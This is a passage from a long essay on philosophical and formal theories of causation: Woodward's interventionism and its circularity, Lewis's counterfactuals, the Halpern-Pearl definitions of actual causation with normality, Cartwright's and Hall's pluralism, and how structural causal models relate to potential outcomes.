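2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
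3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from any on the route from I through X to Y.

In a drug trial, I could be a coin toss, X taking the drug and Y recovery. The first condition fails if patients ignore the toss. The second fails if there is a placebo effect, because receiving the drug then helps people even if the drug itself does nothing. The third fails if a doctor replaces the toss with her own judgement and treats the strongest patients, because their strength both gets them treated and helps them recover. The fourth fails if the hospital gives the treated patients better food.

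To find out whether X is a *direct* cause of Y, one also holds the other variables in the model fixed, by separate interventions. Suppose the two influences of birth-control pills on blood clots cancelled exactly. Intervening on the pills alone would then not change the number of clots. But if the number of pregnancies were also held fixed, increasing pill use would increase the number of clots, so the pills are a direct cause of clots in a model of these three variables.

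Since the conditions do not mention people, the moon could cause tides before anybody existed. But perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull and meet all four conditions. A massive body that dragged the moon out of place would also pull on the sea, which violates the second condition. Woodward replies that an intervention is possible in the relevant sense if a well-supported theory lets us work out what would happen, as Newton's does here. This keeps the moon as a cause of the tides, but only by using a rather weak sense of "possible".

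### The charge of circularity

All four conditions contain the word "cause" or depend on it, so Woodward has not defined causation in other terms. He accepts this and thinks no such definition is possible, a view that the failures of Reichenbach and Suppes give some support. He aims to show how causal claims are connected with each other and with experiments.

He also argues that the circle isn't vicious, because the conditions don't mention any link from X to Y. To establish that the coin toss is an intervention, a researcher has to know that it determines who takes the drug and that it can affect recovery only through the drug, but she doesn't have to know whether the drug works. Woodward points out that Pearl's definition lacks this advantage, because it requires an intervention on X to leave certain mechanisms intact, including any that leads from X to Y.

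Woodward's account is also informative, because it contradicts other theories. It implies that a gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have saved it. Philosophers who hold that a cause must transfer energy or something similar to its effect have to deny this.

Michael Strevens argued in 2007 that the definitions are still circular. Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, left that dispute aside and asked how anyone could apply them. To test the drug, a researcher needs an intervention I₁ that causes patients to take it. According to Woodward, this means that some intervention I₂ on I₁ would change who takes the drug. But I₂ must cause I₁, which requires a possible intervention I₃ on I₂, and so on. The second condition, that I₁ affects recovery only through the drug, starts another regress. To check it, the researcher has to block that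 route with a further intervention on the drug, which she must first identify as an intervention.

Woodward had replied to Strevens that we already know a coin toss is an intervention. Baumgartner agrees, but says we can't have learned this from Woodward's definition, which would take infinitely many steps to apply. We may have used a rule of thumb, such as that the toss comes before the treatment and is correlated with it. But we need some way to check a rule of thumb. A buyer can judge a gold ring by its price because a chemist could analyse the metal, whereas nobody has completed the corresponding check for even one cause. Baumgartner concludes that people who trust the coin toss must understand causation in some other way. He recommends either defining causation without interventions or treating it as a basic notion, as Pearl and Spirtes do.

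In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014) think the circularity is a problem about how causal knowledge begins, not about what "cause" means. They compare it to defining a law as a rule made by a legislature, and a legislature as a body that the laws authorize to make rules. Nobody could use these definitions to identify the first law, but they may still be a correct account of what a law is.

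Their solution returns to the view of Menzies and Price. A small child can learn, without checking any conditions on interventions, that shaking a rattle makes a noise. This simple notion of causation doesn't cover events that are not actions, so people later extend it into something like Woodward's, keeping most of their earlier causal beliefs. Some of those beliefs will be wrong, for the same reason that a doctor can be fooled by a placebo, but people can use the rest to correct them. This seems a good answer to Baumgartner, provided that causal knowledge doesn't need a starting point beyond doubt.

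### Lewis's small miracles

David Lewis tried to avoid the circularity. In his theory, in the simplest case, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. To decide what would have happened, we look at the possible worlds without the first event that are otherwise most similar to ours. In 1979 Lewis ranked the criteria for similarity. The most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is to match the actual course of events exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small, local violations.

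This gives the right answer about the barometer, which is that the falling needle did not cause the storm. If the needle had not fallen, the storm would still have come. This is because a world in which the air pressure falls as it actually did, and a tiny miracle holds the needle up, matches our history for longer than a world in which the pressure stayed high and there was no storm.

None of Lewis's criteria contains a causal term, so his account reduces causation to non-causal terms, which Woodward's does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lewis's ranking somewhat ad hoc, and suggests that it works because it roughly picks out the relationships that are stable under interventions. A follower of Lewis could answer that interventions reveal causes because they resemble small miracles.

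The two accounts sometimes disagree. Suppose that Y is 3 if and only if X is 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's account, the claim "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true, because X is already between 1 and 3 in our world and no world is more similar to ours than ours is. For an interventionist the claim is false, because setting X to 2 would give a different Y. Someone who wanted to control Y would need the interventionist's answer. Luke Glynn has proposed a compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability* discusses. He keeps the equations of causal models but interprets them with counterfactuals like Lewis's, to avoid the circularity.

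### Omar and Sofia

The circle can also reappear when somebody tests a causal model, as Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both have mean 0, their variances are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that they have no confounder, but he doesn't know which causes the other. If N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, two models fit his data perfectly:

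A → B: A is N(0, 1), and B = A + noise, where the noise is N(0, 1);
B → A: B is N(0, 2), and A = B/2 + noise, where the noise is N(0, ½).

Sofia is certain that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5, and predicts that A will still be N(0, 1). If B caused A instead, A would become N(2.5, ½). Omar makes three attempts:

| Attempt | A | B | Sofia's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(2, 4) | N(0, 7), covariance with A of 3 | B is not 5, so try again |
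| 2 | always 1 | always 5 | You intervened on A as well |
| 3 | N(0, 1) | always 5 | As I predicted, A causes B |

If Sofia's prediction means that A will be N(0, 1) however Omar makes B equal 5, the second attempt refutes it. She seems to mean that A will be N(0, 1) if Omar makes B equal 5 *without changing the distribution of A*. But A was N(0, 1) to begin with, so this is true whichever way the arrow points. Someone who believed that B causes A could likewise say that Omar must have interfered with A in the third attempt, and keep rejecting attempts until A came out as N(2.5, ½).

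### An impossibility result

Jørgensen and colleagues formalize the dialogue's argument as a theorem. They distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a model. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if its prediction is correct whenever an action counts as an intervention. Under Sofia's interpretation, an action counts as an intervention exactly when the model correctly predicts the result. Every model that fits the observational data is then valid, so no experiment can refute such a model.

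One would like a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues take for granted that an action can count as setting B to 5 only if B is then 5, and they list four further properties that seem desirable:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
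- **D3.** Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- **D4.** An action that creates a dependence ruled out by the graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that an interpretation with all four properties is the same as Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the distribution. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By D4, the distribution it produces is compatible with the graph, so the model contains some intervention b that would produce the same distribution, even if b has to replace the mechanism of every variable. By D1, the action counts as b. By D3, it still counts as d when b is also under consideration. By D2, the model must then predict the same distribution for d as for b, which is the distribution the action produced. The prediction for d was therefore correct. The proof works for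 any model that fits the observational data.

### Ways out of the circle

Experiments can refute a model only if the interpretation lacks at least one of these properties. Jørgensen and colleagues construct several such interpretations, and Omar's attempts show the drawbacks of these interpretations.

An interpretation without D1 can count only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. A variable that still depends on those causes counts as untouched. In Omar's first attempt, B still varied with A, so the attempt counts as an intervention on A alone. Sofia's model predicts that B will then have mean 2 and variance 5, but B had mean 0 and variance 7, so under this interpretation her model is refuted. Yet her model may be true, because Omar may have disturbed both quantities. The interpretation also prevents the third attempt from refuting the rival model.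 When B is always 5, A cannot vary with it, so Omar counts as having intervened on A too.

Without D2, an action can count as setting B to 5 whatever else it does. The third attempt then correctly refutes the model in which B causes A. But the second attempt refutes Sofia's model, even if A does cause B. Without D2, a true model is sure to survive only if every available action behaves like an intervention on a single variable.

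An interpretation without D3 can use Sofia's rule when some intervention under consideration predicts the result, and a ranked list of interventions when none does. The second attempt refutes her model if she considers only setting B to 5, but not if she also considers setting A to 1 and B to 5 together. She can therefore avoid refutation by considering more interventions.

Without D4, an action may count as an intervention even if it creates new dependencies. Under the interpretation that Jørgensen and colleagues build this way, experiments can refute only models whose graphs leave some pair of variables unlinked. Both of Omar's models link A and B, so no experiment could refute either.

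Their last proposal lacks both D1 and D2, and counts only the simplest action that would carry out an intervention. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week, and the participants start exercising to protect their hearts. The study would no longer measure the effect of smoking. Yet the researchers can't require that only smoking change, because smokers also carry lighters and take breaks. Lewis made the same point about kangaroos, whose tracks in the sand could hardly stay the same if they had no tails. It seems natural to say that smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to take up smoking.

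This requires a measure of simplicity from outside the model, and the choice of measure can determine whether the model is refuted. In one example, a player chooses among six places, three on the left and three on the right. The player wins at two of the places on the left and loses at the third, so a model based on random choices predicts that going left wins two times in three. The prediction is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place there at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the player always ends up at the losing place, and the model is refuted.

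Woodward's conditions also conflict with D1. If Omar disturbed both A and B, and the result happened to match Sofia's prediction, Woodward would deny that Omar had intervened on B alone. Randomized trials avoid Sofia's mistake in a similar way, because their protocol specifies in advance of the results what counts as assigning the treatment. Jørgensen and colleagues think that successful science often relies on such restrictions without stating them. They expect this to work less well for coarse variables, which people can change in many different ways. They also expect it to work less well when a language model proposes an experiment that a human carries out, because the two may understand "intervene only on B" differently.

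Causal models can therefore still be tested, but the theorem shows that a test also needs a judgement about what the experimenter did, which the model cannot supply. If a prediction fails, either the model or this judgement may be wrong. Woodward's conditions help with the judgement, but applying them to Omar requires some knowledge of what his actions cause, which raises Baumgartner's question again about where such knowledge comes from.

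### Axioms instead of a definition

All this counts against the formalization of causation only if a formalization has to be a reduction. Clark Glymour, whom Baumgartner quotes, distinguishes two kinds of philosophical theory. A Socratic theory, like those in Plato's dialogues, tries to define a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions. A Euclidean theory starts from assumptions and works out what follows from them.

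Baumgartner gives an example of what the Euclidean approach can do. Suppose that I, Y and Z are each correlated with X, and that any two of the three are independent given X. If we assume the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, four graphs fit: X may cause all three, or any one of the three may cause X, which causes the other two. If we also assume that I is an intervention on X, the only graph left is the one in which I causes X, and X causes Y and Z. We can reach this conclusion without defining "cause". But we have shown only that it follows from the assumptions, so it could still be false if I is not an intervention.

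Other successful formalisms also leave basic terms undefined. The axioms of probability do not settle whether a probability is a frequency or a degree of belief, and set theory does not define "set". By this standard, it is not a defect that "intervention" is a causal term. Glymour and Henk de Regt object to Woodward's account only as an analysis of what "cause" means. Gijsbers and de Bruin illustrate their complaint with the rule that if n is a natural number, so is its successor. The rule identifies numbers only once we add that 0 is a natural number. A causal formalism likewise needs some causal facts to start from, such as the fact that a coin toss decided who took the drug.

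Like geometry, it also needs a connection to the world. A surveyor who treats light rays as straight lines can measure the angles of a large triangle, and could find that they do not add up to 180 degrees. If she called a ray straight only when they did, she would be following Sofia's rule, and no measurement could be evidence against Euclid's geometry. Random assignment can provide this connection for causal models, but many of their variables cannot be randomly assigned.

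## The view that there are several kinds of causation

Pearl and Woodward both treat causation as a single relation, which an intervention on the cause would reveal. Pluralists think that people use the word "cause" for several relations, and that structural causal models capture only some of them. Nancy Cartwright supports this view with examples of the causal laws that scientists and engineers use, and the philosopher Ned Hall supports it with cases in which one particular event causes another.

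### Cartwright's carburettor

In *Causation*, Cartwright reviewed six theories of causal laws, including those of Suppes, Pearl and Woodward. She found that each works fairly well for the kind of system its supporters had in mind and fails for systems that other theories handle. Pearl, for example, had illustrated his theory in a lecture with a diagram of a circuit in which someone could change the input to each part separately. In such a system it makes sense to replace one equation and keep the others.

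Cartwright's counterexample is a carburettor, which mixes petrol with air for an engine. One equation gives the airflow as a function of air pressure, another gives the petrol leaving a tube, and a third gives the petrol that reaches the chamber. The shape of the chamber affects all three, because engineers save space and material by making one piece of metal serve several functions. Changing one equation requires redesigning the carburettor, which changes the others too.

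A supporter of Pearl could add the shape of the chamber to the model as a variable, then use the model to predict the effect of widening it. But do(x) means overriding one mechanism and leaving the rest alone, and this may be impossible in a carburettor. Cartwright thought Pearl's method answers one causal question among several, and that this question makes sense only for systems with separable mechanisms. She did not conclude that the method is wrong.

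She also objected that an arrow leaves out much of what people know. In one of Pearl's examples, farmers fumigate the soil to control eelworms and grow more oats. The fumigant might poison the young worms or smother their eggs, and it might also enrich the soil or clog the roots. Pearl draws the same kind of arrow in every case. Cartwright calls verbs such as "smother" and "compress" thick causal concepts. Smothering implies causing, but she denies that anyone can define it as causing plus non-causal facts. In her view, the world contains many different relations of this specific kind, and they share no interesting feature. The general word "cause" is useful because a formal system attaches inferences to it. If a set of laws satisfies Pearl's assumptions, his theorems apply to it.

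The objection that arrows leave out the kind of causation is weaker than the objection about carburettors. Arithmetic also leaves out whether people are counting sheep or planets, and this makes it more useful. The missing detail matters mainly when it would show that an intervention is impossible or would have side effects.

### Dependence and production

Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* distinguishes two relations between events. One event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event *produces* another if it helps to bring it about, as when a stone breaks a window. The two relations usually occur together, but Hall gives an example of dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber to its target. Hundreds of miles away, her escort, Billy, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but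 nothing travels from the shot to the bomber. When Hall informally asked people whether the shot was a cause of the bombing, their answers varied a lot.

Hall argues that if dependence is enough for causation, three plausible principles are false, including that a continuous chain of events connects a cause to its effect and that whether a process is causal depends only on the laws of nature and the process itself. Suppose that the enemy's base would have ordered him home if Billy had not shot him down. Billy's shot and Suzy's flight would be the same, but the bombing would no longer depend on the shot.

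The remaining principle is that a cause of a cause is a cause. The enemy pilot got up that morning because his alarm clock rang. If it had not rung, Billy would have had nobody to shoot, and the bombing would not have happened without his shot. The principle therefore seems to imply that the alarm helped cause the bombing. But without the alarm, the pilot would have stayed in bed and the bombing would have gone ahead anyway.

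Hall concludes that the three principles are true of production and false of dependence. Dependence also covers omissions, such as a failure to water a plant, and he thinks omissions cannot produce anything. He admits that ordinary talk about causes may not divide cleanly into these two kinds. Strevens replies that there is a single underlying causal "stuff", which people discuss at a more concrete and a more abstract level. Even if he is right, the equations of a causal model seem to belong to the abstract level, since they specify what would change with what and can leave out the process in between.

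### Who broke the bottle?

The best evidence for pluralism comes from actual causation, the relation between two particular events when one caused the other. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. The test fails here because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown.

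Let ST, BT and BS be 1 if Suzy throws, Billy throws and the bottle shatters, and 0 otherwise. The simplest model has one equation, in which ∨ means "or":

BS = ST ∨ BT.

The equation treats the children exactly alike, so no rule that looks only at the equation and the values could single out Suzy. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for whether each child's stone hits the intact bottle, SH and BH. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the richer model is

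SH = ST,
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH,
BS = SH ∨ BH.

In the actual case BH is 0 and everything else is 1. According to the definition that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, an event or combination of events is an actual cause of an outcome if

- the event and the outcome both happened,
- the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and some set of other variables, possibly empty, had kept their actual values, and
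- no smaller part of the combination passes this test.

To test Suzy's throw, we keep BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. SH is then 0, so the bottle survives (BS = 0), and Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy's stone still hits the bottle, which shatters whichever other variables we keep at their actual values, so Billy's throw is not a cause. This matches the reason most people would give, that her stone hit the bottle and his did not.

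In Hall's terms, Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. But Halpern's definition doesn't always pick out production. Any event that passes the but-for test also satisfies the definition, since the set of variables kept fixed can be empty. Billy's shot in the war story is therefore a cause of the bombing under this definition.

### Three versions of one definition

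Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, let people suppose that other variables had different values from their actual ones. They could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown. To prevent the same argument from working for Billy, a further clause required the outcome to still occur in the imagined situation when the supposed cause is present, even if variables on the way to the outcome return to their actual values. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have hit the bottle. But returning BH (whether Billy's stone hits) to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole, so Billy's throw does not count as a cause.

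Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots:

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C.

A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner, who dies. If we imagine instead that B shoots and C doesn't, the death depends on A's loading the gun. The original definition therefore counted A's loading as a cause of death, even though nobody fired that gun. The 2005 version required the outcome to still occur when we undo part of the imagined change. If we keep C from shooting but let B go back to not shooting, the prisoner lives, so A's action no longer counts as a cause.

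The 2005 version also has other counterexamples. In one, three switches can each be at −1, 0 or 1, and a lamp is on if at least two of them are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. A matches neither, so it seems to contribute nothing. But if we imagine B at 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 and off with A at 0, so A's position counts as a cause under this version. In another, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the two opposing voters count as causes of the victory, because we can imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the newcomer.

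The 2015 version removes these verdicts by requiring the variables held fixed to keep their actual values. This also makes the old extra clause unnecessary and the definition easier for a computer to check. Its drawback appears when lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. The earlier versions count each as a cause of the fire, but the new one counts only the two together and calls each "part of a cause". Halpern knew of "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition was right, and hoped only to show that his was useful. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) still presents all three versions.

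### The same equations with different verdicts

The forest fire obeys the equation

fire = lightning ∨ match.

Now suppose that an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives:

survival = no poison ∨ antidote.

The equations have the same form, and in both stories everything on the right-hand side is true. Most people say that the lightning was a cause of the fire but that the antidote was not a cause of the man's survival. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values cannot match both judgments. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, both the lightning and the antidote are causes. Under Halpern's 2015 version, each is only part of a cause, so the problem remains.

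Another case has the same structure as the bottle case. Two bodyguards want to fake a rescue, so one adds an antidote to a man's coffee and the other, seeing that it is safe, adds poison. Without the antidote, there would have been no poison, and the man would have lived anyway. But if we hold fixed that the poison is in the coffee, his survival depends on the antidote, just as the shattering depends on Suzy's throw if we hold fixed that Billy's stone doesn't hit. The antidote is therefore a cause of his survival under all three versions. Most people disagree, because it only countered a threat that would not have existed without it.

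*Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes from such pairs that any definition needs more than structural equations. Hall and others suggested adding information about what is normal, and Halpern (2008) used this idea to repair the 2005 definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) developed it in *Graded Causation and Defaults* by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. The ranking can reflect statistics, morality, laws or how a machine is supposed to work. An event now counts as a cause only if the imagined situation without the outcome is at least as normal as the actual one.

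The imagined situation for the forest fire contains neither lightning nor arson. It is more normal than what happened, so the lightning is still a cause. The imagined situation for the first antidote contains poison and no antidote. It is less normal than what happened in one respect and more normal in another, so the two cannot be ranked and the antidote is not a cause.

Experiments suggest that people do take norms into account when they judge causes. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told people about a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are not. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem arose only because both took a pen. In a later study, on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages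 were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When the professor was allowed to take pens too, they were 3.0 and 3.53.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Normality has not settled the matter. Between 2020 and 2025, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther published seven definitions of actual causation, which they divided among three rival approaches. In one approach, a cause is something without which the effect would disappear. In another, a cause is something that brings about the effect when added to a situation that leaves both cause and effect open. In the third, a cause is a member of a minimal set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Beckers (2026) proved in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that their latest definition can be written in all three ways. This is a small case of different formulations agreeing, but their agreement does not show that the definition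 is correct.

Beckers tests Andreas and Günther's definitions with two stories. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while her supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if she loses her nerve. At the hospital, a trainee surgeon saves the victim while her supervisor stands by, ready to operate if she does not. The stories have the same structure, and it seems natural to say that each trainee caused the outcome. But the last three definitions let us set aside the supervisor's readiness only if it is abnormal. Being ready to murder someone is abnormal and being ready to save a patient is not, so by these definitions the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not cause the survival.

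Halpern and Hitchcock's rule seems to have the same difficulty, since a situation in which both surgeons let the patient die is less normal than the actual one. One of their referees worried that their account could never count a normal event as a cause if its absence would be abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock could rank the situations differently, because they deliberately leave open what counts as normal. Their formalism can therefore be used to represent many opinions about causes, but not to decide between them.

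It is also unclear how to test a definition. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) observes that nobody can show that such definitions are sound in general, except perhaps with examples, and Beckers points out that people disagree about many of the examples. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) contrasts this with general causation, which every existing framework defines precisely, and notes that some researchers have stopped looking for a single definition of actual causation. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, similarly concludes that no philosophical theory completely reduces causation to something else, but that some distinguish several useful concepts, including direct cause and actual cause.

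### General effects and particular causes

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that we should look for objectivity in the equations rather than in actual causation. Once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is a fact about which equations describe the effects of interventions on them. Naming the cause of a particular event is a more specialized task, which often serves to assign responsibility, so it is no surprise that norms affect it. The people arguing about Suzy and Billy disagree about which throws to call causes, though they all agree on what would happen to the bottle for every combination of throws.

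This is a good defence of the mathematics of general effects. A doctor choosing between two operations needs to know how likely each is to succeed, and she can find out without deciding what caused an earlier patient's recovery. The failure to define actual causation is therefore no reason to distrust the adjustment formula or a randomized trial. But the defence does not answer Cartwright's objection, because her carburettor example raises a problem about general laws.

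Questions about particular causes also matter in their own right, especially in court. Suppose that one company dumps 100 kg of a pollutant into a river, another dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Halpern's 2015 definition makes only the first company a cause. Under the earlier versions, the second company is also a cause if the first could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kg, but not if its only options were 100 kg or nothing. So people can agree on the facts and the equations and still disagree about who killed the fish. Halpern notes that the law would typically hold the second company partly responsible.

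In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one. They think this is useful because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model is better. But the stories about the fire and the antidote show that people can accept the models and still disagree about causes. Structural causal models have captured what would happen under interventions, at least where the mechanisms are separable, and have made disagreements about particular causes more precise. But they have not captured everything people mean when they say one event caused another.

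## Whether the structural and potential-outcomes formalisms say the same thing

Two formalisms describe what would happen under an intervention. Neyman and Rubin start from potential outcomes, while Pearl starts from structural equations and calculates the potential outcomes from them. If the two formalisms agree, the formalization of causation passes the same test as that of computability, where Church's and Turing's definitions turned out to be equivalent.

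Pearl says the structural and potential-outcomes formalisms are equivalent, and that a theorem in one is a theorem in the other. Keith Markus objected in 2021 that the equivalence is weak, because the comparison inherits the limits of structural causal models (SCMs) and leaves out whatever doesn't translate into them. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) quotes both opinions and works out exactly which potential-outcomes models an SCM can reproduce.

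### The laws of potential outcomes

A potential-outcomes model is a table like the one for the six manured plots. It has a row for each unit, a column for each potential outcome the researcher considers, and a probability for each row. The entries are almost unrestricted. An SCM also produces such a table, but its entries all come from one set of equations, so they must obey certain laws.

Write Z(w) for the value that Z would take for a given unit if someone set W to w, where W can be one variable, several or none. Three of the laws are:

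- *Effectiveness*: setting X to x gives X the value x.
- *Composition*: if Y would be y anyway, setting it to y changes nothing else. In symbols, if Y(w) = y and Z(w) = z, then Z(w, y) = z.
- *Reversibility*: if setting Z to z would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make Z equal z, then Y would be y without either intervention. In symbols, if Y(w, z) = y and Z(w, y) = z, then Y(w) = y.

Statisticians rely on a simple case of composition whenever they use data to estimate causal effects. If a patient took a drug and recovered, statisticians assume that she would also have recovered if a researcher had given it to her. Without this assumption, which they call consistency, they could not use actual outcomes to learn about potential ones.

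Reversibility matters only if variables influence each other in a loop, because in models without loops it follows from composition. Suppose Ann goes to a party if and only if Bob goes, and Bob goes if and only if Ann goes. Sending either of them would make the other go, so by reversibility both go. But the same reasoning implies that both stay at home, so the law excludes this model, whose equations have two solutions. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) points out that the early papers omitted a condition the law needs, which is that Y and Z must be different variables. Otherwise the law would imply that a variable already has any value someone could set it to.

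David Galles and Pearl introduced these laws and proved in 1998 that, for models whose variables have a known causal order, a short list of axioms is complete, meaning that every statement true in all such models follows from the axioms. Their proof covered only statements without "or" and "not", although some of their axioms needed those words. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), Halpern allowed "or" and "not" and no longer required a known causal order. He proved that the three laws, with ordinary logic and the rule that each variable has exactly one value under each intervention, are complete for all models whose equations always have a single solution.

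A statistician who accepts the laws can therefore derive everything that SCMs in general imply about potential outcomes, without writing an equation. This is the best support for Pearl's claim, but it leaves open whether statisticians accept the laws.

### Which tables come from equations

An SCM *represents* a table if it gives the same joint probabilities for all the potential outcomes in the table. A table is *full* if it has a column for every variable under every possible intervention. Ibeling and Icard assume effectiveness and prove that some SCM represents a table exactly when the table can be extended to a full one that obeys composition and reversibility.

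Any SCM produces a full table that obeys the laws, and any full table that obeys the laws can be produced by an SCM. A full table includes the value each variable takes when all the others are held fixed, for every combination of their values. For each unit, these entries define the variable's equation, and the laws ensure that the equations reproduce the rest of the table.

Followers of Holland's motto "no causation without manipulation" leave out columns for interventions they consider meaningless. An SCM can still represent their table if the missing columns can be filled in a way that satisfies the laws. Sometimes this is impossible, even though the columns already in the table satisfy them.

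### The effect among compliers

In many trials, some patients don't take the treatment they were randomly assigned. In the 1990s Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin showed how to estimate a drug's effect on *compliers*, the patients who take it if and only if assigned to it. They divided the effect of assignment on recovery by its effect on taking the drug. For example, if assignment raises the share who take the drug by 50 percentage points and the share who recover by 10, the drug raises recovery among compliers by 10/50, or 20 percentage points. The method assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told, and that assignment affects recovery only through the drug.

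Ibeling and Icard give a family of models in which both assumptions hold and the ratio is still wrong. Everybody is a complier, there are four types of patient, and ε is any number from 0 to ¼:

| Type | Share of patients | Drug, with assignment also set | No drug, with assignment also set | Drug, nothing else set | No drug, nothing else set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ − ε | recovers | stays ill | recovers | stays ill |
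| B | ¼ − ε | stays ill | recovers | stays ill | recovers |
| C | ε | stays ill | stays ill | recovers | stays ill |
| D | ε | recovers | recovers | recovers | recovers |

In the two columns where the researcher also sets the assignment, the outcome is the same whichever assignment she chooses.

Since everybody complies, the effect of assignment on taking the drug is 1. If the researcher assigns everyone to the drug, types A and D recover, which is ¾ of the patients. If she assigns nobody to it, types B and D recover, which is ¼. The usual ratio is therefore

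(¾ − ¼) / 1 = ½,

whatever ε is. To find the effect of the drug itself, one uses the last two columns. Types A, C and D recover with the drug and types B and D without it, so the effect is

(¾ + ε) − ¼ = ½ + ε.

A trial that randomizes only the assignment gives the same results for every ε, so it cannot detect the error.

The error comes from type C. A patient of this type would recover if the researcher gave her the drug and left her assignment alone, but would stay ill if the researcher gave her the drug and also set her assignment, whether to the drug or to going without. No SCM allows this, because a patient whose assignment is left alone still has one assignment or the other, and by composition, setting it to the value it already has changes nothing. She should therefore stay ill when the researcher sets only the drug. The table itself doesn't violate composition, because it has no column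 for the assignment she would have in that case. If the column were added, either assignment in it would contradict her recovery.

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin excluded such patients by assuming that the outcome under the drug alone equals the outcome under the drug and either assignment. They presented this assumption as notation, but the proof depends on it. In an SCM, the assumption follows from composition and the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard conclude that much of the potential-outcomes literature tacitly assumes something like representability. Markus is right that potential-outcomes models are more general than SCMs, but here the people using potential outcomes did not want the extra generality.

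### When composition seems to fail

Composition can seem to fail when a description is too coarse. Suppose a patient took a small dose of aspirin and recovered, but a large dose would have left her ill. A researcher who records only whether people take aspirin, but has the large dose in mind when writing down potential outcomes, will report that she took aspirin and recovered, but that she would have stayed ill if given aspirin. Rubin's SUTVA rules out such hidden versions of a treatment.

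Ibeling and Icard prove that every failure has an explanation of this form. Any potential-outcomes model is an abstraction, or coarser description, of a more detailed model that an SCM can represent. But this result has limited explanatory value, because their proof builds the detailed model by making a separate copy of each variable for each intervention, and the details of such a model need not correspond to anything real, such as a dose.

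### From graphs to potential outcomes

Even when the models match, the two camps state their assumptions differently. Pearl's followers draw a graph, and Rubin's write conditions on potential outcomes. A graph translates into two kinds of condition. The first is that once a variable's direct causes are set, setting anything else makes no difference to it. The second is that variables without a hidden common cause respond independently. Ibeling and Icard prove that these conditions, together with the general laws, capture everything a graph implies, provided that the variables with hidden common causes form separate groups in which every pair shares one. They left other graphs as an open problem. In the opposite direction, some conditions on potential outcomes can't be translated into a graph. For example, a graph with an arrow from assignment to taking the drug can't express the assumption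 that nobody defies their assignment.

In 2013 Thomas Richardson and James Robins combined the two notations in *single-world intervention graphs*. To draw one for the kidney-stone data, one splits the treatment variable in two. One half is the operation that the doctor would have chosen, and it keeps the arrow from stone size. The other half is the operation that the researcher imposes, say open surgery, and the arrow to the result starts there. The result becomes a potential outcome, success(surgery):

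doctor's choice ← stone size → success(surgery) ← surgery.

The only path from the doctor's choice to success(surgery) is a fork through stone size. By d-separation, the two are independent among patients with stones of the same size. Statisticians assume this condition when they adjust for stone size, but here we can read it off a graph.

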